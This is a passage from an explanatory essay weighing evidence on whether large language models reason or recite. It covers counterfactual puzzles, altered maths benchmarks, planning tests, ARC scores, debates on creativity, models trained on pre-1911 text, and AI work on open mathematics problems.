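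Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 and people on grids of digits with one entry missing. On the original grids, where the gap was always at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When the gap was in a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score. Neither pure reasoning nor pure recitation easily explains why GPT-4 could cope with unfamiliar symbols but not with an unfamiliar layout.

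*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) attributes LLMs' errors on shuffled alphabets to difficulty with counting. Solving these problems requires finding each letter's position in a list, which LLMs of the time did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. However, the version without code had to reply with only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, so the improvement could have come from the code or the written reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. That makes counting a less convincing explanation for errors on the simplest problems, though finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track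 of several.

Both teams used models that are now old. Neither tested a reasoning model, an LLM trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where models would fail. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when a task is common online and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

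A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though decoding takes the same steps. GPT-4 correctly decoded a shift-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered with a fluent but almost entirely invented sentence, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

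GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. It correctly reversed 97% of word lists when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected to be difficult for the models, so these scores don't measure the models' average ability. But the gap between likely and unlikely answers is good evidence for their theory, because they predicted it.

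In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests a year later on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that the accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, the model formed acronyms from the first letter of each word (the common task) 100% of the time and from the second letter (the rare one) 99.9% of the time. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting a list of words that all began with "i". The model also still did better when the correct answer was a more likely piece of text. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more tokens of reasoning for the unlikely ones.

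Neither reasoning nor recitation alone explains these results. The unlikely messages were strange enough that o1-preview almost certainly hadn't seen them, so it must have followed some procedure to decode 47% of them. The procedure was unreliable, and when it failed, the model tended to produce something that sounded right.

### School mathematics with the numbers changed

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems, and for years developers cited scores on it as evidence of mathematical reasoning. The questions and answers in a public test can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, and a high score may then reflect memory.

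To check for this, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the new sets. The researchers suspected that the original problems had leaked into the training data, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

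Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and o1-preview's accuracy also fell noticeably. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark usually didn't help. The researchers hypothesised that LLMs copy reasoning steps from their training data. They also said, without testing any pupils, that if a pupil understood the mathematics, the pupil's results wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed.

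The results for changed numbers were weaker than they looked. A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a drop of a few points may be chance. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others, and found a significant drop in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which could account for the drop in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, did just as well on the new versions when it wrote a program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that its trouble was with arithmetic. They thought that repeating learned patterns was the best explanation for only two models. But they did not test problems with irrelevant remarks added,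 which had caused the largest drops, and all of their models were small.

Newer models seem to handle distractions much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that adding distracting material made accuracy collapse in only one of the models it tested, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. This may be partly because the test is now in the models' training data. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that GSM-Symbolic was public before the cutoff date for Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, so the model's good results could come from better reasoning or from familiarity with the test. An altered test stops being a check on memory once it becomes well known, but test designers can avoid this by generating new problems for every run. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025)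 proposes using ciphers to do this. When letters were shifted by 12 places, GPT-4o got at most 36% of ordinary text exactly right.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) set a harder test, making 13 kinds of changes to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, all leading models at the time. The first two results are close to what one would expect if the models were applying a general procedure. Openly available models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 coped when the researchers substituted words but scored zero on some versions that distorted the text. Distorted text is harder to read, so these failures may not be due to weak mathematics.

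Sometimes the altered test is plainly harder. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two reasoning models on pattern-completion puzzles from IQ tests, written out as symbols. On a new version with longer patterns, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the puzzle contained, o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0% and DeepSeek R1 from 80.6% to 23.2%. The drop shows that the models' ability had limits, but it can't show that they had been reciting, because a model that reasons could find the new puzzles harder too.

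### Stacking blocks in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University applied the same idea to planning. Their benchmark, PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a classic problem called Blocksworld. A hand can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or take it off, and the solver has to list the actions that turn one arrangement into another. The "mystery" version keeps the same rules but gives the actions and conditions misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and the conditions for each action have names like "harmony" and "province". An ordinary planning program solves both versions equally easily because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

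GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No earlier LLM had solved more than 5% of the disguised set. The researchers acknowledged the improvement but found that o1-preview solved only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. When a problem had no solution, o1-preview usually produced a plan anyway.

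By late 2025 the gap between LLMs and planning programs had narrowed further. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a strong planning program, when the things in the problems had their normal names. Disguising the names still reduced the accuracy of every LLM they tested, but less than in earlier studies. Kambhampati's statement that LLMs cannot produce executable plans fairly summarized the results in 2023 but no longer does. Part of his criticism still stands, because names still influence models' plans when they shouldn't.

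### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to make a problem harder in small steps without changing its logic, so they used four puzzles that come in any size: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocksworld and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

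"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On small puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy dropped to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Models given the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same size.

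Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Three of its objections deserve an answer.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. The models had to write out every move, 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens, fifteen disks need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. Ten disks need only about 10,000, so the limit explains failures on the largest puzzles but not on those with ten disks or fewer. Lawsen also noticed that models sometimes said they were stopping because the pattern was clear, and the Apple team counted those answers as failures.

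Another is that the study mistakenly included some impossible river crossings. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models were bound to score zero on those.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and in a small trial they could write one. This shows that they could produce the method, but it isn't strong evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, since the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

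In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with these objections in mind. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time so that length was not a problem, but the models still failed at around eight disks. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

So the models did fail at the Tower of Hanoi, but mostly because they made slips in carrying out a long procedure. This would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains nothing from being told it again. Gary Marcus, who welcomed the Apple paper, acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. MAKER, which took a vote on every move, later completed a million moves without a mistake.

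A smaller result from the Apple paper is better evidence about whether models recite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few examples of river crossings that size. Each move in the river crossing may also be harder to find, since no simple rule gives the next step, but familiarity probably explains some of the difference.

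### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at any particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weights, his formula is an average over many tasks:

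intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose a program plays a new board game well after ten million practice games, and a person reaches the same level after fifty. They have equal skill, but the person needed far less experience and so is more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet put the idea into practice with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows usually about three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every square right. In one task, each input has green lines on a black background, and the output is identical except that yellow fills any area the lines enclose. A person sees this almost at once. The tasks require no specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such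 as objects, counting and inside versus outside. Each task has its own rule, and the organisers keep some tasks secret for scoring, so nobody can memorise the answers.

LLMs scored poorly on the benchmark for years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet concluded that larger models were becoming more skilled but not more intelligent in his sense. In an August 2024 talk, he said that LLMs could not scale to AGI and that their apparent progress on known weaknesses came from human annotators fixing those weaknesses one by one.

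In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the test, try an early version of its reasoning model o3. o3 scored 76% in a cheaper configuration and about 88% in an expensive one that cost an estimated $4,500 per task. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that, unlike earlier GPT models, o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks. He suggested that it was searching through possible chains of thought for one that worked. He didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some tasks that people find very easy, and he expected it to score below 30% on the harder version of the test he was preparing.

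ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has tasks that combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, and the average test-taker scored about 60%, compared with about 4% for the cheaper configuration of o3. The table gives scores that ARC Prize has verified since then, with the cost per task in brackets.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
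|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, cheaper configuration (December 2024) | 76% ($200) | 4% ($200) |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 67% ($1.01) | 16% ($2.17) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54% ($15.72) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 98% ($0.52) | 77% ($0.96) |

Zvi Mowshowitz reports the 98% score and its cost in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Models therefore took about five years to score near 100% on the first test, and went from almost nothing to 77% on the second in eleven months.

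### Did developers train for the test?

Some of the rise comes from training aimed at ARC. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had been trained on 75% of the public practice tasks. This is allowed, since the practice tasks exist to teach the format, but it makes the comparison with GPT-4o unequal. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53% at its medium setting. The winners of ARC Prize's 2025 competition used a small model trained on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per task, beating Grok 4, a far larger and more general model.

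ARC Prize found another sign in late 2025 while checking a version of Gemini 3. Models receive the grids as digits, each standing for a colour. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which digit meant which colour, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning, so it must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. In *ARC Prize 2025 Results and Analysis*, the organisation concluded that current models' reasoning is tied to what they know in a way that human reasoning isn't.

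But even a model that knows the format has to work out a secret task's rule from two or three examples and apply it without error. By 2026 leading models did this on nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only repeat patterns, unless "patterns" includes methods for finding new rules. In a 2025 study of a related set of puzzles, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as the answer. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. Accuracy alone therefore probably overstates how well models grasp the ideas the puzzles are meant to test.

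By Chollet's own measure, ARC scores alone can't show whether models reason or repeat patterns, because his formula divides by experience and only the developers know how many ARC-like tasks their models have practised on. A score of 98% would be impressive after three hundred practice tasks, but much less so after ten million.

### Moving the goalposts

With each new ARC test, Chollet tries to find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. When he discussed o3, he said AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with such tasks. Supporters of LLMs complain that when a model does something critics said it couldn't, the critics name something else. Chollet's successive tests, which now include a set of interactive games called ARC-AGI-3, can look like an example, but his criterion has stayed the same. He said before anyone solved ARC-AGI-1 that solving it would not amount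 to AGI. Because he picks formats that defeat current models, the first scores on a new test are uninformative. How quickly the scores rise, and how much special training that takes, is better evidence.

Kaj Sotala's 2025 post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* takes a more extreme position. Sotala, a writer on AI, collected simple tasks that models got wrong. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although a solver program needed only 15. In a story set in a world where people live for centuries, Claude kept giving a teenage character "decades" of experience. Sotala thought the models were applying the nearest standard template without checking whether it fitted. He took the failures as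 strong evidence that current approaches won't produce AGI without a breakthrough, and added that he wouldn't change his position at all if a future model passed all of his tests.

This is partly reasonable, even though it sounds like a refusal to consider evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that LLMs can or can't generalise. A model that can generalise would fail a simple new puzzle 10% of the time, and one that can't would fail 80% of the time. After a failure, the probability that LLMs can generalise falls from 50% to 11%. After a pass, it rises to 82%. Now suppose the puzzle has been public for a year and developers have trained their models on it. A model that can generalise would pass 98% of the time and one that can't would pass 95% of the time, so a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 51%.

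The same numbers show where Sotala's rule goes wrong. If failing a new puzzle is strong evidence against generalisation, passing it must be evidence in favour, unless developers have had a chance to train on it. One commenter on the post reported that o3 had solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program. OpenAI released o3 at almost the same time as the post appeared, so it can't have trained the model on Sotala's puzzle. Claude had already solved the puzzle with code, but only after Sotala asked it how to approach such puzzles in general. He had complained that models know the right method but fail to apply it without a hint, and o3 applied it without one. This was only one puzzle, but it should have changed his view a little.

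He seems to have been more open in practice than his rule suggests. In the post he said he would reconsider if scaling went back to improving generalisation as fast as it once had. He also started out about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, but lowered that to 30% at most after discussion in the comments.

The claim that LLMs only repeat patterns becomes untestable when critics attribute every success to training on similar problems, without checking, and every failure to a lack of reasoning. When a training set covers much of the internet, critics can nearly always find some similar problem in it. A critic could avoid this by writing new problems after a model's training has ended, keeping them private, testing people on them too, and saying beforehand what score would count against the claim. Supporters of LLMs also need to say beforehand which failures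 would count against their view, because they can dismiss any failure as the result of a bad prompt or a problem that the next model will fix.

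## Can a model trained on existing text produce new ideas?

Many critics argue that because a model is pretrained on existing text, it can only recombine old ideas. This claim is ambiguous, because nearly everything new is a recombination of something. *Hamlet* rearranges 26 letters, and every proof in geometry rearranges a few axioms and rules. To make the claim definite, critics have to specify which kinds of recombination a model can't produce.

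The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden provided a useful vocabulary for this in *The Creative Mind* (1990), which distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone compares an atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new within accepted rules, such as a chess opening nobody has played.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had been thinking of such molecules as open chains.

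LLMs can already combine familiar things, as when a chatbot writes a sonnet about a tax return, so critics mostly deny that they can do the third kind, and sometimes the second. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues from his own career. He got top marks throughout school and could predict the exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found he couldn't invent anything that wasn't in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories. He thinks good students and inventors have different abilities, and that LLMs resemble the students. But someone who is only good at school still has general intelligence, so Wolf's comparison is more relevant to whether LLMs can transform science than to whether they can reach AGI.

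Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A machine that rediscovered relativity without having read about it would be creative only in the first sense, while one that solved an open problem would be creative in both.

### Theories that run against the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg illustrate the argument with the example of heavier-than-air flight in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). On their account, an LLM works from what people have already said, while people form theories about causes, sometimes against the data they have, and then look for evidence. Around 1900 the data seemed to count against heavier-than-air flight, since many attempts had failed and eminent scientists such as Lord Kelvin dismissed the idea. A model trained on the writing of the time would probably have given the same answer. The Wright brothers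 divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, worked on each, and flew in December 1903.

But a language model doesn't have to repeat the majority view. It assigns probabilities to text based on context, so a question about what a flying machine would need makes different text likely from a question about whether one will ever fly. The writing of 1900 also included Otto Lilienthal's measurements of lift and reports of his glider flights. The Wrights used his figures, found that their own gliders produced less lift than expected, and built a wind tunnel to take new measurements. A model that can't run experiments couldn't have done this, however good its theories. The Wrights' confidence was valuable because they could test it. Plenty of people have held theories against the evidence and been wrong, including everyone who has tried to build a perpetual-motion machine.

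Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, makes a similar case in *LLMs can't jump* using general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three types of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He grants that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, but denies that it could have come up with those assumptions.

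Zahavy's main evidence is that Einstein had so little data to explain. Newton's law of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Einstein reached his key assumption by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy regards this thought experiment as a physical simulation in Einstein's mind, and proposes giving machines simulated worlds in which they can intervene.

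The point about errors applies only to training. A model writing a chain of thought can work on any difficulty that someone can put into words, such as the one Einstein faced, that Newton's gravity acted at a distance while the new theory of electromagnetism described fields. Zahavy himself says that an AI could plausibly find contradictions like this in the literature. Einstein's assumption also explained why an object's resistance to being pushed is proportional to the pull of gravity on it. Earlier experiments had shown this to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it.

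A model would still have to propose the right explanation. Zahavy points out that ARC puzzles require a small leap of this sort, from a few examples to a hidden rule, and models now solve most of the puzzles in the test's first two versions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that LLMs can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when interpreting symptoms, and denies only that they can invent a cause nobody has described in words. The ARC scores don't refute this narrower claim, but the claim relies heavily on one discovery and on Einstein's recollections of how he thought.

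### Can a model do better than its sources?

Suppose three weak chess players often reach the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake, but each makes a different mistake. A model trained on their games would give the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If software always picks the model's most likely move, it will play the best move every time, although each player found it less than half the time.

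Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a transformer on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always played its most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their games were less varied. If all three players in the example had made the same mistake, that mistake would have had a 60% probability and the model would always have made it.

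So a model can outperform everyone it learned from, but this mechanism only removes their scattered errors. The best move must already appear in the games, and more often than any alternative. Averaging the opinions of physicists in 1906 would not have produced general relativity, because none of them had thought of it yet.

Reinforcement learning could do more, because it rewards successful attempts whether or not a person has ever made them. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues argued that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They let models attempt each problem many times and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

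pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving the harder one is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, while the trained model would solve only the first.

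Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The training seemed to make methods the base model already had more likely, and some rarer ones less likely.

Three replies appeared the same year. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and found that the trained models kept their lead when only correctly reasoned answers counted. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt they ran. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for solving problems that applied one operation to the result of another.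 It then solved problems with longer chains than it had practised on.

The dispute is partly about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If training raises the chance of a proof from one in a trillion to one in two, the model has technically only become more reliable, but most people would say it has learned to prove the theorem.

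### Discoveries and falsehoods

A model that goes beyond its training data also risks producing false statements. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study discovery and hallucination together. They start from an earlier theory of hallucination by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this assumption implies that any new statement a model generates is almost certainly false, and that no learning algorithm can make discoveries.

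This is close to a mathematical version of the recombination argument, and it exposes a weak premise. Known facts often make some unseen statements far more likely than others. A chemist who knows which compounds are stable can guess at new ones with much better odds than chance. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. If the frontier statements a model produces are true with average probability γ, then:

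expected discoveries / expected falsehoods on the frontier = γ / (1 − γ)

The model produces one falsehood for every discovery at γ = 0.5, and nine at γ = 0.1. Safer guesses improve the ratio but stay close to what everyone already knows.

The theory also limits how often a model can make discoveries. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the chance that a statement is a discovery is at most about β times the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, the same share used to predict errors about birthdays. If 20% of the facts occur once and β is 0.5, at most about 10% of the model's statements can be discoveries.

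Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained openly available models on datasets with different shares of one-off facts. The models had to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a result that came after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more one-off facts consistently made more discoveries. Both tasks are exploratory in Boden's sense, since the rules for writing a formula or a DNA sequence stayed fixed. The theory assumes that a frontier exists and doesn't explain how a model might find a new kind of statement.

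### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that would require such a change. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI.

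The cutoff is necessary because current models were trained on text about relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights had to pick out which of two theories was a reinterpretation. One pair consisted of Einstein's theory and Hendrik Lorentz's, which kept the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the descriptions named the theories, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers renamed every term. Even with the terms renamed, it got relativity right every time because it could recognise the formula. The experiment involved one small model and only 60 trials in each condition, but it shows how easily recall can be mistaken for insight.

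A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it seems. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have the assumption that Zahavy uses as his main example of the jump. Success would still be remarkable, because the model would have to find other assumptions, including the idea that mass curves spacetime. But to test whether a model could make Einstein's first jump, the training text would have to stop in 1906.

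Nobody seems to have run Hassabis's test at close to the scale of a frontier model. The nearest attempt is GPT-1900, which Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it has 3.29 billion weights and was trained further on physics texts, then with reinforcement learning on contradictions in physics. Its prompts present evidence that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, and the model has to reason about why the old physics fails. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, however bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets of energy.

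This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The prompts presented the important observations as a problem, already selected from everything known in 1900, so the score doesn't measure unaided discovery. The rewards used in training may also have helped, because the grader probably knew how physicists eventually resolved the contradictions, and that knowledge could have influenced which lines of reasoning were reinforced.

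Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question about general relativity but report no attempt to answer it, and their model could have learned the theory from its training text anyway. They tested it on the programming language Python, which didn't exist when that text was written. Given a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem, models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better. All their correct programs were a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For one problem, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by moving each letter forward five places. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus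 to a minus, which produced a program that was new to it but only a very small step from the example.

### Why neither success nor failure would be clear

Modern knowledge easily gets into collections of old text. Libraries add catalogue notes, editors add introductions, and some documents carry the wrong date. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-weight version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers during post-training, which could have introduced more modern knowledge. Even one leaked page about curved spacetime could distort the result of the Einstein test.

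Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to prevent leaks with a model called TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the texts, and in post-training they used only responses made from words in documents written before 1914. They still say that leaks are difficult to eliminate completely. Both teams checked their models by measuring the probability they assigned to descriptions of historical events, and found that it fell for events after the cutoff. This is weak evidence of a clean cutoff, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found a similar fall in other models of older text whether or not their training data stopped in 1840. One of those models had been trained on a collection that included the test document.

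A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because these models do poorly on much easier tasks. Luo and colleagues compared several of them on multiple-choice school science questions, where random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Training text ends | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
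| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, since some of the questions concern things nobody knew when their training text was written. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions roughly halved the gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design. Even so, if GPT-1900 can't reliably answer school science questions, its failure to invent relativity is almost no evidence of what a much stronger model could do.

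Building a stronger model from old text is difficult because little of it exists and much of that is in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If LLMs can't pass the Einstein test because there was too little text in 1911, that would show how inefficiently they learn, since Einstein had far less to read. Chollet defines intelligence by this kind of efficiency.

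### Open problems in mathematics

Researchers can avoid leaked answers by testing current models on problems nobody has solved. The training data may contain the ingredients of a solution, but not the solution itself. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check every logical step of a proof written in the formal language Lean.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an LLM had for the first time resolved a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's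 agents reached their proposed solution in 88 hours but that it followed earlier human research.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Reports of the number of results range from 377 to 706. OpenAI said that those without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Some papers were later corrected or withdrawn, according to an AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), but the summary doesn't give a number. The size of the release is therefore a poor guide to how many of the results are correct or important.

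Mathematicians have closely examined one AI result, OpenAI's proof of the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The important zeros all lie in a strip of the plane between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that they lie exactly on the line at ½. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that they stay some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford calls the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far.

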